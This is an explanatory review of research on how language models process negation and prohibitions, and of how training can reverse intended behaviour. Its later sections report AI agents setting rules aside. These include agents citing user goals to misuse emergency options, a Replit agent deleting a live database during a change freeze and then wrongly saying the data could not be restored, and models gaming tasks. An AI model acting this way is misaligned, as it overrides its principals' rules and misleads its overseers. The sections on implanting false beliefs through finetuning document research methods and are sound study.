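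Accuracy near 50% could mean that the models were guessing. To find out, Zhou and colleagues tested versions of one model, OLMo 2, saved at different points in its training. Its accuracy on negated prompts dropped sharply early on and then recovered. Guessing wouldn't produce such a drop, which suggests that the model first learned a bias toward the affirmative answer and only partly overcame it.

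They then used ablation to find what was overriding the response to "not". From a chosen layer onward, they restricted attention so that each token could draw information only from itself and the first token of the text, which carries no meaning. The feed-forward networks in those layers kept running. Accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5% to 67.8% in Llama 3.1 8B, from 45.2% to 65.9% in Mistral 7B, and to between 64% and 69% in the others. The best starting layer was always in the second half of the model. Accuracy on affirmative prompts had almost reached its final level by that layer, so the later attention layers contributed little that the model needed for affirmative prompts.

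These gains are somewhat inflated, because Zhou and colleagues picked the best layer for each model using the same prompts they used to measure the improvement. The models still got about a third of the negated prompts wrong, so late attention can't be the only problem.

### Suppression and construction

Zhou and colleagues also asked how the models reach correct answers. Under the suppression hypothesis, a model promotes animals in general and then suppresses the amphibians. Under the construction hypothesis, it first builds a representation of "not an amphibian", which then directly promotes suitable answers.

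Zhou and colleagues looked for evidence of both mechanisms with the logit lens, a technique that treats one component's output as the model's final output and lists the words it makes more or less likely. In middle layers, attention made "solid" more likely when the prompt contained "not gas", and "inland" more likely when it contained "not located near the ocean". A language model labelled these lists and found words related to the negation's meaning among the promoted ones in over 80% of examples, and words for the original idea among the suppressed ones in over 30%. They conclude that models both construct the negation's meaning and suppress the original idea, but rely more on construction. The threshold was generous, since one related word among the top ten in any of nine layers was enough, but the gap between the two figures is wide.

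The two studies agree on much of how models process "not". Attention first carries "not" to the nearby words it modifies, and attention in the middle layers then passes the result to the last token. The locations also roughly match in Llama 3.1 8B. Yoon and colleagues found that subtracting the negation signal had its greatest effect at layer 13, and Zhou and colleagues found the most important attention around layer 14. Both studies also find that when a model fails, it has usually responded to "not", but too weakly to change the answer.

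Zhou and colleagues attribute the failure to a separate shortcut in later layers that overrides a sound computation of the negation. Yoon and colleagues attribute it to the computation itself, which may push too weakly against the answer it should avoid, or push toward it. In place of the negated answer, Zhou and colleagues find a representation built to fit the particular thing negated, while Yoon and colleagues find a default that stays much the same whichever answer the model has to exclude.

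Their prompts may account for much of this second difference. "An animal that is not an amphibian" names the class to exclude, so a model can build the opposite idea from words in the prompt, whereas "What is not the capital of Spain?" never mentions Madrid. The model would have to retrieve Madrid before it could deliberately exclude it, and the negation signal weakens that retrieval. Both explanations could therefore be right about the prompts they cover, and neither study has shown which one better describes a long document with many negations.

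### Is "What is not the capital of Spain?" a fair question?

People rarely ask for something that is not the capital of Spain, because almost any answer would do. Someone who got the question by text might well assume that "not" was a slip and reply "Madrid". Yoon and colleagues told the model that vetted their questions to judge grammar, not naturalness, and to accept questions that would be unusual in conversation. Three people verified samples of the questions and of the scoring, but they report no human score for answering the questions, so we don't know how often people would also repeat their original answer when "not" is added.

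Some of the prompts are incomplete sentences, such as "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not". Kassner and Schütze ran into a difficulty with prompts like these in 2019, when the top predictions for "The capital of X is not ___" were words such as "listed" and "known". They judged this reasonable, because people write sentences with those endings more often than they write that a country's capital is not Paris.

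Reading the negation as a user's mistake could also explain why models repeat an answer more often when they are more confident in it. The more confident a model is that Madrid is the capital of Spain, the more reason there is to read a negated question as a slip. But this doesn't justify answering "New Delhi" to "What is by no means the capital of India?", since users are unlikely to type "by no means" by accident. Yoon and colleagues' averages combine all the wordings, so they don't show how much of the repetition can be justified this way. The wording does affect the answers, as Gemma 3 12B repeated its answer for some forms of negation and changed it for others in 150 of 400 factual questions.

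Wording matters at least as much for more capable models. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) tested 29 models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. After a premise such as "Savir must be at the party", they asked either "Is it incorrect that it is probable that Savir will be at the party?" or the same question beginning "Is it not correct that". They scored "no" as the right answer to both. On questions like these, Opus 4.7 scored 78% with "incorrect" and 21% with "not correct", while Sonnet 4.6 scored 79% and 18%.

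Scores that far below 50% mean the models were systematically giving the opposite answer. This is understandable because in ordinary English, someone who agrees with a statement would answer "yes" to "Is it not correct that...?" Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that the question is ambiguous, and a person might easily score as badly as Opus 4.7.

Part of Hasan and colleagues' answer key is also doubtful. The premise that Savir might be at the party doesn't imply that he probably will be, so they count "yes" as the right answer to "Is it false that it is probable that Savir will be at the party?" But the premise doesn't rule out that he probably will be, so "no" is at least as defensible. Opus 4.7 scored 25% on negated questions about invalid inferences like this one. The evidence that the most capable of these models mishandle "not" therefore comes largely from questions that careful people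 could also read in two ways. Hasan and colleagues also turned off step-by-step reasoning wherever a model allowed it, though people often use these models with reasoning on.

### Ordinary sentences

*Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (Tan and Blanco, 2026) collects estimates that negation appears in over 28% of sentences in books, 27% in conversation, 13% in biomedical papers and about 9% in Wikipedia. The paper's own list has 214 negation cues, including "no longer" and "rather than". The two studies of how models process negation cover only explicit markers such as "not", so they leave much of this variety untested.

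*CONDAQA* (Ravichander, Gardner and Marasović, 2022) is a benchmark that gets closer to normal reading. People chose Wikipedia passages containing a negation and wrote questions about what it implied. One passage says that nearly all of a man's possessions were destroyed "with the exception of a guitar and an automobile", and the question is whether he could use his guitar after the fire. The question writers also made three edited versions of each passage, one that paraphrases the negation, one that changes its scope (for instance, so that the fire destroys the guitar too), and one that reverses it. A model is consistent if it answers the same question correctly for the original and the edited passages.

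Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, give these scores for people and two language models:

| | People | o3-mini | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original passage right | 91.9% | 72.4% | 78.8% |
| Consistent after a paraphrase | 93.6% | 69.6% | 76.5% |
| Consistent after a change of scope | 86.5% | 55.5% | 62.8% |
| Consistent after a reversal | 88.2% | 56.9% | 67.3% |
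| All four versions right | 81.6% | 45.9% | 48.5% |

The differences between the rows are more informative than the overall gap. A paraphrase doesn't change the meaning, so a model that misses it loses few points. A change of scope altered the correct answer to 71% of the questions, and a reversal altered 78%. People scored 7 points lower on changes of scope than on paraphrases, and each model scored about 14 points lower. We would expect this if the models sometimes answered the edited passage as though the negation still applied to the same words as before.

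Negation accounts for only part of the gap. The questions also require common sense, and o3-mini was inconsistent on DROP, a comparable test about quantities, where it answered all the questions in a related group correctly only 54% of the time. Both models date from around the start of 2025, so current models probably score higher.

Results were worse on a task closer to checking a summary, though the models were small. Seo, Moon and Lim (2025), in *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models*, took statements that models had to judge as faithful or unfaithful to the facts, and had GPT-4o insert one "not" into each to flip the correct verdict. Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell from 77% to 55% on answers to questions, from 78% to 45% on dialogue and from 66% to 52% on summaries. Half the statements were faithful, so its accuracy on the versions with "not" was close to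 chance. Inserting "not" mechanically makes for odd sentences, but that doesn't excuse the errors here, because the task was to judge each statement as written.

Together, these tests show that some models misread negation in ordinary passages as well as in strange questions. But we can't convert Yoon and colleagues' repetition rates into a rate of inversions in translations or summaries. A translation model only needs to carry over the "not" in its source text, while a model asked for something other than the capital of Spain has to come up with an alternative. A model could easily fail at one of these tasks and succeed at the other.

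The link between confidence and repetition may be the more useful guide to ordinary text. If it holds there, inversions should cluster where the model gives the affirmative version a high probability, as in notes on a heart attack patient who had no chest pain. Neither Yoon and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues tested this. Such clustering would make inversions more harmful, because a doctor reading the note would also expect chest pain and be less likely to notice the mistake.

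## Instructions not to do something, and how they are reversed

A system inverts an instruction not to do something by doing that thing. *Prompts in the Wild* (2026) analysed prompts that developers had built into their software, and about 31% contained at least one negative instruction.

A system can break a prohibition in three ways that look the same from outside. Suppose a hospital tells an AI assistant, "Do not send patients their test results until a doctor has approved them", and a patient receives unapproved results.

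- In a misreading, the assistant gets the instruction wrong, for instance by taking it as an order to send the results.
- In a slip, the assistant reads the instruction correctly and could repeat it, but produces the forbidden thing anyway, perhaps by copying the results into an appointment reminder.
- In a workaround, the assistant reads the instruction correctly and sets it aside for another goal, perhaps by using an emergency channel that needs no approval.

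Misreadings and slips are inversions because an error reverses the instruction somewhere between the text and the action. A workaround can harm the patient just as much, but in that case the assistant understands the rule and gives something else priority. Clearer wording may prevent a misreading, but it helps much less when the system already reads the rule correctly.

Asking the system to restate the rule is a good test for misreading. Telling a slip from a workaround is harder, because it depends on why the system acted, and the reason it gives may not be the real one.

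### Misreading "should not"

*Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (Elkins and Chun, 2026) tested whether models treat "should" and "should not" as opposites. It gave 16 models 14 ethical dilemmas. In one, a repairman can't afford surgery for his daughter and could easily rob a store. The model saw either "He should rob the store" or "He should not rob the store", and had to agree or disagree.

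To compare the two versions, Elkins and Chun score an answer 1 if it favours the action, by agreeing with "should" or disagreeing with "should not", and 0 otherwise. A consistent model has the same average score on both versions. *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (Elkins and Chun, 2026), a companion audit, applied the same method to 23 models and 39,975 answers. It used the same number of dilemmas and many of the same models, so it isn't an independent confirmation.

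| Share of answers scored as favouring the action | 16 models: "should" | 16 models: "should not" | 23 models: "should" | 23 models: "should not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 24% | 77% | 29% | 80% |
| US commercial models | 25% | 34% | 25% | 40% |
| Chinese models, mostly commercial | 37% | 21% | 31% | 27% |

In the 16-model audit, the small open models disagreed with 76% of the "should" proposals and 77% of the "should not" proposals, so on average "not" made almost no difference to their answers. This is a simpler explanation for why they seem to approve of robbery once someone says it is wrong.

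The scale also exaggerates the problem. Two trained coders read 198 of the answers. The scale counted 102 of these as favouring the action, but the coders found that 39 of the 102 did not. In 25 of those 39, the model's explanation opposed the action. The models had to give their decision before their explanation, so these cases look more like slips than misreadings. A person could reasonably reject both "should" and "should not", but only one of the 198 answers treated the action as optional.

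Both audits included two longer framings, such as "not save his daughter if it means he must rob the store". With these framings, the small open models' score rose to 100% in one audit and 97% in the other. Elkins and Chun caution that the framings also add a condition and draw attention to the goal, so negation alone can't explain the result. The same caution applies to the larger audit's headline figure, which is the gap between each model's highest and lowest scores across all four framings. The average gap was 0.81 for open models and 0.36 for both commercial groups. Elkins and Chun attribute the difference to the commercial developers' investment in alignment, but the open models were all small, so size could explain part of it.

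Commercial models were also affected. On the robbery dilemma, the US models' score rose from 40% to 98% when "should" became "should not". In the larger audit, turning on step-by-step reasoning cut the gap for xAI's Grok 4.1 from 0.48 to 0.23, but it helped other model families less.

These were judgements about what someone else should do, and Elkins and Chun haven't tested whether the results carry over to orders. Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested language models on rules containing "must" and "must not". They used a puzzle from psychology that has four cards and a rule such as "If blood is spilled, the nurse must wear gloves". Each card says on one side whether there was blood and on the other whether the nurse wore gloves. The solver has to pick the two cards that could reveal a broken rule, in this case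 "blood" and "no gloves".

Without worked examples, the reasoning models gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3 32B solved at least 98% of these puzzles, while the much smaller Gemma 3 4B solved 17.5%. Models that failed tended to pick cards whose words appeared in the rule, whether or not the rule negated them. This habit helps with prohibitions, because the card to check is the one that names the forbidden act. The smaller gpt-oss-20b picked the correct second card for 55% of rules of the form "if this, must" and 95% of rules of the form "if this, must not". A model can therefore score well on prohibitions while mostly ignoring "not". Still, the stronger models' near-perfect scores on every form of rule suggest that they seldom misread a single, clearly stated rule.

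### Producing the forbidden word

The previous section suggested that inversions might cluster where a model gives the affirmative version a high probability. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) found this pattern with forbidden words. Rana gave the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 prompts that each had one natural one-word answer, such as "The capital of France is ___", along with a version of each prompt that told the model not to use that word.

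Rana calls the pull toward the forbidden word semantic pressure, or P₀. It is the probability that the model starts its answer with that word when no instruction forbids it. To calculate it, Rana multiplies the probability of each spelling, such as "Paris" or "PARIS", by the chance that the word then ends, so that "Parisian" doesn't count, and adds up the results.

The model answered each prompt containing a prohibition 16 times, giving 40,000 answers. This curve fits the share that broke the rule:

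P(violation) = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 × P₀), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

- At P₀ = 0.1, the bracket is −2.67, and the predicted violation rate is about 6%.
- At P₀ = 0.9, the bracket is −0.47, and the predicted rate is about 39%.

The model used the prohibited word in a measured 5% of cases for prompts with P₀ below 0.2 and 44% for those with P₀ of 0.8 or above. The prohibition still had an effect in the upper group, where the model would otherwise have used the word at least 80% of the time. The curve describes averages, and results varied widely among prompts with the same P₀.

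A popular explanation is that naming a word primes the model to say it. To test this, Rana compared P₀ with the word's probability after the prohibition. A prompt counted as a failure if the model's most likely answer still contained the word. The prohibition raised the word's probability in 27% of the 624 failures and 13% of the 1,876 successes. Those figures imply that the model failed on about 41% of the prompts where the probability rose and 22% of the rest. Priming is therefore a real risk, but most failures happened without it. In 40% of failures, the prohibition lowered the probability by more than 10 percentage points, but not enough to keep the word out of the model's most likely answer.

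*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) offers similar evidence. When a prompt tells a model not to mention a concept, the concept is still detectable in the model's internal numbers, but usually less clearly than when the prompt simply mentions it.

Inside Qwen, failures and successes look alike until layers 22 to 27, the last six of its 28. Among prompts with P₀ of at least 0.8, the word's final probability without the prohibition was 0.94 in failures and 0.93 in successes. With the prohibition, it was 0.86 in failures and 0.22 in successes. In failures, the last layer's feed-forward network pushed harder toward the forbidden word, and its attention pushed less against it. Rana then used activation patching to replace the activations at the answer position with those from the run without the prohibition. This changed almost nothing in layers 0 to 17, but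 in the last layer it raised the word's probability by 0.38 in successes, undoing part of the prohibition's effect.

This study tested one small model on single words. Obeying a prompt such as "Do not use the word 'Paris'" also means giving a wrong answer or none, so some violations could reflect a preference for the correct answer, which would make them closer to workarounds than slips.

### Forgetting to hold back in long tasks

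In longer work, models can restate a rule correctly and still break it. Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, gave seven models research briefs with fixed constraints and a list of banned moves. A scripted user then pressed for changes with requests such as "Make it more novel". When asked to restate the brief along the way, the models scored 97% for accuracy. Human raters still found a violated constraint in 36.6% of proposals written under pressure, compared with 7.7% of those written in one go.

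Because the restatements were accurate, misreading is an unlikely cause. Not every violation was an inversion, since exceeding a budget isn't the opposite of keeping to it. The scripted user was also asking for additions that made the constraints harder to meet. The rates for individual models are uncertain because they depend on the judge. They ranged from 8% to 93% with Claude Opus 4.6 and from 42% to 99% with GPT-5.4.

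Models may stop following prohibitions sooner than requirements as a conversation gets longer. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, gave models eight formatting rules at the start of a software debugging session and later asked for a detailed report. Mistral Large 3 obeyed "Never use bullet points" in 73% of trials when the report came at turn 5, but in only 33% at turn 16. It included a required incident number in every trial. Three of the four models with rule-by-rule data showed this difference, while Gemma 4 31B almost never broke any rule.

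One possible reason is that each earlier reply contains the required phrase, which the model can copy, while obeying a prohibition leaves nothing to copy. Gamage blames the growing amount of other text, which draws attention away from the rules. The study used harmless formatting rules, and asking for a long report encourages bullet points, so the rates may not apply to a rule such as "Never reveal a password". The results do show that a system can pass a check on what it must include while breaking a rule about what it must leave out.

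### Same instruction, different words

Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, isolated the effect of wording by keeping the task and the automatic checker fixed. They asked for answers of exactly N words, with N between 5 and 12, and phrased that one requirement in many ways. These are the averages for 11 models:

| Instruction | Answers of the right length |
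|---|---|
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words | 50.1% |
| Answer using exactly N words | 49.5% |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words | 46.9% |
| Never use more or fewer than N words | 40.8% |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words | 39.0% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N | 28.9% |
| Use no word count except N | 18.7% |

The last row comes from a separate run, in which the plain instruction scored 49.2%.

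Only the three best instructions contain the phrase "exactly N words", and one of them wraps it in a double negative. Perhaps the models respond to the familiar phrase more than to the logic around it, though Zhan and colleagues didn't test that. Negation is only part of the difficulty, because a positive instruction that broke up the phrase, "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N", also did badly. That instruction scored 36.7% on nine models, compared with 54.9% for the plain version and 33.8% for "Avoid using any number of words other than N".

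An answer with nine words instead of eight isn't an inversion, but a second test, which required a given keyword exactly once, came closer to producing inversions. When the instruction used avoidance wording, seven models left the keyword out in 59% of answers, compared with 23% for the positive wording. The models may often have taken an instruction to use a word once as an instruction to avoid it.

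The effect is sometimes reversed. When the task was to return data in JSON, a strict format, avoidance wording did best, at 21%, and positive wording did worst, at 13%. The weak wordings didn't confuse people. All five human annotators agreed that "Your answer should have no length other than N words" required exactly N words, yet the models' success rate was 12 points lower than with the plain version.

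### Agents that set the rule aside

AI agents, which carry out tasks by running commands and using software tools, can break a rule they have read correctly. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 open models in 97 workplace scenarios where an agent could finish its task only by breaking a rule, such as by paying a bill that lacked a signature. Agents broke the rule in 8.5% of runs when the user stated it and the software urged them to keep going, and in 43.6% when the same rule appeared only in an internal document.

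In 98% of the violations of document rules under this pressure, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before the agent first used a work tool. An AI judge examined a sample of 98 of these violations and found that in 87 the agent had written the rule down before acting. The agents usually justified the violation by citing the user's goal, and they often used an emergency option that the situation didn't qualify for. Counting these workarounds as inversions would make models look worse at reading prohibitions than they are.

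Real incidents are harder to classify. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit when it deleted a live database during a declared freeze on changes. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives. Tom's Hardware quotes the instruction as "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". Afterwards the agent wrote that it had violated explicit instructions and had panicked on seeing empty query results.

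The agent's admission suggests that it hadn't misread the rule, and trying to fix an apparent problem looks more like a workaround than a slip. But the agent's account is weak evidence, because it also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, and he then restored it.

The second case is a misreading by the system as a whole. Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked the agent OpenClaw to suggest emails to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". In a post reproduced on Simon Willison's weblog, Yue explains that her inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, a step that shortens a long conversation so the model can continue. Compaction dropped the instruction, and the agent then did the opposite of what she had asked and began deleting emails. The model may have followed the shortened text faithfully, but that text no longer included the instruction.

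Someone else suggested that standing instructions to be proactive had caused the deletions, which would make removing those instructions a workaround. In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue replies that she had already deleted all the ones she could find. The agent also kept going after she wrote "Do not do that" and "Stop don't do anything". It isn't clear whether the software had passed those messages to the model, so we can't infer how the model interpreted them.

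### Wording a prohibition

The safest starting point is to describe the wanted behaviour briefly and positively, in familiar words. "List the emails you would delete, then wait for my reply" tells an agent what to do, while "don't act yet" only rules something out. Zhan and colleagues' JSON result shows that this approach isn't always best, so developers should test several wordings on the model they plan to use.

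Many prohibitions have no positive equivalent. For these, Rana suggests not naming the forbidden word, for instance by banning all cities instead of "Paris". *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) suggests "focus on Y instead of X". Neither study tested its suggestion, and Rana's would address only about a quarter of the failures in his data, those where the prohibition raised the word's probability. Leaving out the name can also make an instruction too vague. A discharge sheet that tells a patient to avoid "certain painkillers" is worse than one that names aspirin.

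Using firm verbs is an easy precaution. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), several models complied equally well with "must", "should" and "recommend", but Grok and DeepSeek models complied far less with anything weaker than an order. Stating the rule in the request itself also helps, since Lee and colleagues' agents broke rules far more often when the rules were in documents. In long sessions the rule needs repeating, which restored compliance in Gamage's tests, and any step that shortens the conversation must preserve the rule.

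When violating an instruction would be serious, its wording shouldn't be the only protection. A program can search an answer for a forbidden word before anyone sees it, and an agent without permission to delete a database can't delete one, even if it misreads its instructions. After the Lemkin incident, Replit's chief executive announced automatic separation of test and live databases and a mode in which the agent can only plan.

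## How training can teach a model the opposite of what was intended

In the cases so far, a model mishandled a negation or prohibition while running, and the damage was limited to one answer or task. Training can build a reversal into the model's weights, where it affects every user. This has happened when models were trained on documents that clearly warned that a claim was false, and when a programming error reversed the score that training was meant to raise.

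### Documents labelled as false

In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) made up six false claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level textbook on Python programming. For each claim, they generated about 10,000 varied documents that treated it as true, including Reddit threads about whether Sheeran should have spent £4 million on a training facility.

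They then put several sentences of warning before and after each document. One warning, which Penman (2026) quotes in *Epistemic Goggles*, calls the scenario "wholly imaginary from beginning to end". A more heavily marked version also had a reminder immediately before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim.

Mayne and colleagues finetuned a separate copy of a model on each claim's documents and asked it 50 questions about the claim. Some were open-ended, some asked the model to fill a gap, and some checked that it hadn't just learned to repeat a phrase. The belief rate is the share of answers that treat the claim as true. These are the averages for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large open model from the Chinese company Alibaba:

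| | Belief rate |
|---|---|
| Before finetuning | 2.5% |
| Finetuned on documents without warnings | 92.4% |
| Finetuned on documents with warnings | 88.6% |
| Not finetuned, with the same warned documents in the prompt | 15.3% |

The warnings removed only about 4% of the documents' effect, and the reminders around every sentence made little further difference. The model could interpret the warnings, since it mostly rejected the claims when the documents and their warnings were in its prompt, but it failed to learn from them during training.

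Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found a related difference inside a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B. They used a refined version of the logit lens to measure how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" surfaced in the model's middle layers. The words surfaced strongly when the prompt contained a false fact, but not when the researchers had finetuned the model on documents asserting it. Those documents carried no warnings, so the result is about how models store false claims, not how they learn from warnings.

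Mayne and colleagues also labeled some documents as fiction and others as having a 3% chance of being true, but the belief rate of a smaller Qwen model still rose from 12% to above 97% in every version. The effect appeared in Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (2025) as well.

### Why "did not win" works better than a warning

Mayne and colleagues tried two ways of making the denial stronger. Adding the true story, that Noah Lyles won the race, lowered the belief rate to 39.9%. Writing new documents that described the claim as a myth, with sentences such as "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold", lowered it to 0% for one of the two claims they tested and 7% for the other.

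The 7% came from the claim that Brennan Holloway, an invented person, is a dentist. The finetuned model denied this in open-ended answers but still filled in blanks with "dentist", much as BERT completed "Birds cannot" with "fly". Repeated statements that Holloway is not a dentist had linked his name to the job. When the researchers left words about dentistry out of the training signal, the rate fell to 1.6%.

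This happens partly because finetuning makes a document's own wording more probable. If a document says "Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres" and warns separately that the claim is false, training still strengthens the link between Sheeran and winning. If the document instead says "Ed Sheeran did not win", the model learns to predict the denial as part of the sentence.

A model could still fit the warned documents without asserting the claim elsewhere. It would have to learn that texts with such warnings go on to make false statements. Mayne and colleagues tested whether this solution exists and whether it lasts, using the claim that Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015:

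1. They finetuned a model on the heavily marked documents, mixed with 150 open-ended questions whose answers denied the claim or didn't mention it. The model learned to predict the documents while continuing to deny the claim. Its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts new text of the same kind, fell from 2.00 to 1.12, exactly as far as without the extra questions.
2. They removed the questions and continued finetuning on the documents alone. The belief rate quickly rose.

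Because the losses were equal, the documents alone gave training no reason to prefer the correct reading. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have a built-in bias toward storing a claim as true, but don't know where the bias comes from. Penman suggests that warnings may have too little influence because they make up a small share of each document's tokens. However, reminders around every sentence also failed, which counts against this explanation.

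In a short unpublished experiment, the same team put a paragraph describing the claim in the user's message and the full document in the reply, then trained the model only on the reply. The model didn't take up the claim at all. Perhaps a model is less likely to store a claim when the prompt already contains it, because the model doesn't have to supply the claim itself.

### From false claims to bad behaviour

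Developers also use labelled examples to show a model how it should not behave. Mayne and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on transcripts of an assistant misbehaving, each starting with a warning that the model should not respond this way. The model adopted the behaviour about as often as a model trained without the warnings, especially on questions similar to the training examples. Some other models didn't show the effect.

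Ivanov (2026), in *We should study the analogy between inoculation prompting*, gives a milder reading of the same experiment, in which the warnings helped but the model still behaved much worse than one trained on good behaviour. In a later comment, Ivanov estimated that warnings or similar labels often prevent between 20% and 80% of the bad behaviour. By this estimate, models neglect such labels much less than they do in the results for facts.

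*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) introduced a technique in which developers ask for the bad behaviour in the training prompts so that the model learns less of it. In one test Ivanov cites, this cut the rate at which a model gamed its tasks from 79% to 37%, compared with 0.2% before training. Ivanov finds it odd that a sentence in the prompt can have this much effect when paragraphs of warning have almost none on the facts a model learns.

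A label may limit how broadly a model generalizes from its training examples without stopping it from learning the specific things they show. This would explain why the warned transcripts had their strongest effect on questions like those in training. Nobody has yet tested both techniques on the same data.

### How far the effect reaches

Language models learn from a lot of fiction and still know that Harry Potter isn't real, but their initial training data also includes many documents that plainly describe Harry Potter as a series of books and films. Mayne and colleagues found that such documents help. When half the finetuning documents supported a claim and half denied it within the sentence, the belief rate for the most outlandish claims ended near zero.

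Retracted scientific papers may be a natural example of the effect, because publishers often add a notice but leave the text intact. In rough early tests, the team found cases where a model repeated a retracted paper's conclusions when asked about the subject, but identified the paper as retracted when asked about the paper itself. Copies without the notice may also have been in the training data, so these cases aren't clean evidence of the effect.

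The effect also depends on how the model is finetuned. Ivanov notes that fewer training steps weaken it when the documents contain repeated reminders. Some readers of the paper suspect that slower learning and more varied data would shrink it, but nobody has tested this at scale. In an informal follow-up, naming a fiction writer as the source seemed to work better than a plain denial, but the test used only one claim, and the experimenter later attributed most of the difference to phrasing.

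A second researcher, Penman, reproduced the core result by finetuning Qwen3-8B on documents with warnings, some from Mayne and colleagues and some new. The resulting models identified the claims as fictional only about 9% of the time. For the Sheeran claim, the rate was 22% with or without warnings. Penman then trained an add-on that edits the weight updates during finetuning, which raised the overall rate to about 91%.

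### A reversed score

A reversal can also come from the training code. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained OpenAI's GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a positive and happy tone. People picked the best of four continuations at a time, and a reward model learned to predict their choices and give any continuation a score, r. Training then made GPT-2 more likely to write continuations that scored well.

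High scores alone don't produce good writing. In a test with an automatic sentiment scorer, GPT-2 learned to write strings such as "instantly easily easily easily", which the scorer rated 99.97% positive. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for unnatural text:

R = r − β × d

d is the logarithm of the ratio of the text's probability under the tuned model to its probability under the original GPT-2, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Gibberish has a high d because the original model would almost never write it. The average of d is the KL divergence, so researchers call this term the KL penalty.

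A bug introduced during a code reorganisation flipped the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues write that this would usually produce incoherent text, but that the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. They don't give the algebra, but their description makes sense if "the reward" means the whole of R, including the penalty. Flipping r alone would have left the penalty in place and the text fluent. Flipping R turns the penalty into a bonus for unnatural text, and flipping the penalty's own sign as well turns it back into a penalty.

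The table shows this with made-up numbers and β = 0.1. Training favours the text with the highest value in each column.

| Text | r | d | Intended: r − βd | R flipped: −r + βd | R and penalty flipped: −r − βd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy and fluent | 3 | 10 | **2** | −2 | −4 |
| Sexually explicit and fluent | −4 | 10 | −5 | 5 | **3** |
| Gibberish | −1 | 60 | −7 | **7** | −5 |

A bug flipped the sign of the reward, so training pushed GPT-2 towards the text that labellers rated lowest. Because the instructions told labellers to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even if its tone was positive, GPT-2 quickly learned to write nothing else, however innocent the opening passage. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019) describes the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output".

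The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only when it had finished. They suggested letting any labeller stop a training run, much as Toyota's Andon cord lets any worker stop the production line.

### Objectives that survive a flipped sign

*Hyperexistential separation* (Yudkowsky, 2017) had raised the general problem two years earlier. If an advanced AI system contained an exact description of human values, V, and tried to maximise it, a single flipped sign would make it maximise −V. It would then seek the outcomes people consider worst, including some worse than death. A system with no such description might still kill everyone, but it couldn't aim for outcomes worse than death.

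Yudkowsky first considers adding a decoy term, W, so that the system maximises V + W. W gives an extremely low value to something harmless, such as a piece of paper with a particular code written on it. If the sign of the whole sum flipped, the system would fill the universe with paper. But a system that can redesign itself would notice that the paper is a threat only because of W, and would have a reason to delete W. The decoy also does nothing if only V flips. The OpenAI bug had this kind of net effect, reversing the score but leaving the other term working.

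Yudkowsky would rather leave the worst outcomes out of the objective. People labelling examples would give the same "bad" label to death and everything worse, so flipping the sign wouldn't single out the worst outcomes. If OpenAI's labellers had treated explicit text as no worse than gloomy text, the reversed training wouldn't have made GPT-2 favour explicit text over gloomy text. However, correct training also wouldn't have discouraged explicit text any more than gloomy text.

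Severity weights involve the same trade-off, because a signal that marks the worst errors would steer a sign-flipped run toward them. The weights are still worthwhile for ordinary systems, since errors of unequal severity occur constantly, while flipped signs are rare and easy to test for. Yudkowsky's argument is about outcomes so bad that even a tiny chance of them matters.

In *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, an online discussion of the OpenAI case, one participant estimated a less than one in a million chance that a flipped sign would lead an AI system to kill everyone before anyone noticed. That estimate assumed a system that starts out knowing nothing, which would probably fail to learn. But GPT-2 could already write fluent English when its training signal flipped, and so can any model that developers finetune today. The participant was also wrong that OpenAI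 had turned its system off, because the run finished before anyone saw the problem. Another participant thought an extra hour of checking the code would have prevented the bug, which seems right.

### Why ordinary checks pass

Both reversals leave a model that writes well. The KL penalty kept GPT-2's output close to natural English, so it would have passed a check for grammar or coherence, but anyone who read a few samples would have seen the problem at once.

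Finetuning on false documents is harder to spot. Sutradhar and Roger finetuned models on one false fact each, and the models' scores on three standard tests of knowledge, science and arithmetic stayed within noise of the original model's. The models had become worse at telling real things from invented ones, which those tests don't measure. When Penman finetuned a model on the Sheeran documents with warnings, its score on a set of hard science questions rose from 43% to 48%. Its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 70% to 63%, but a developer could easily take that for an ordinary side effect of finetuning.

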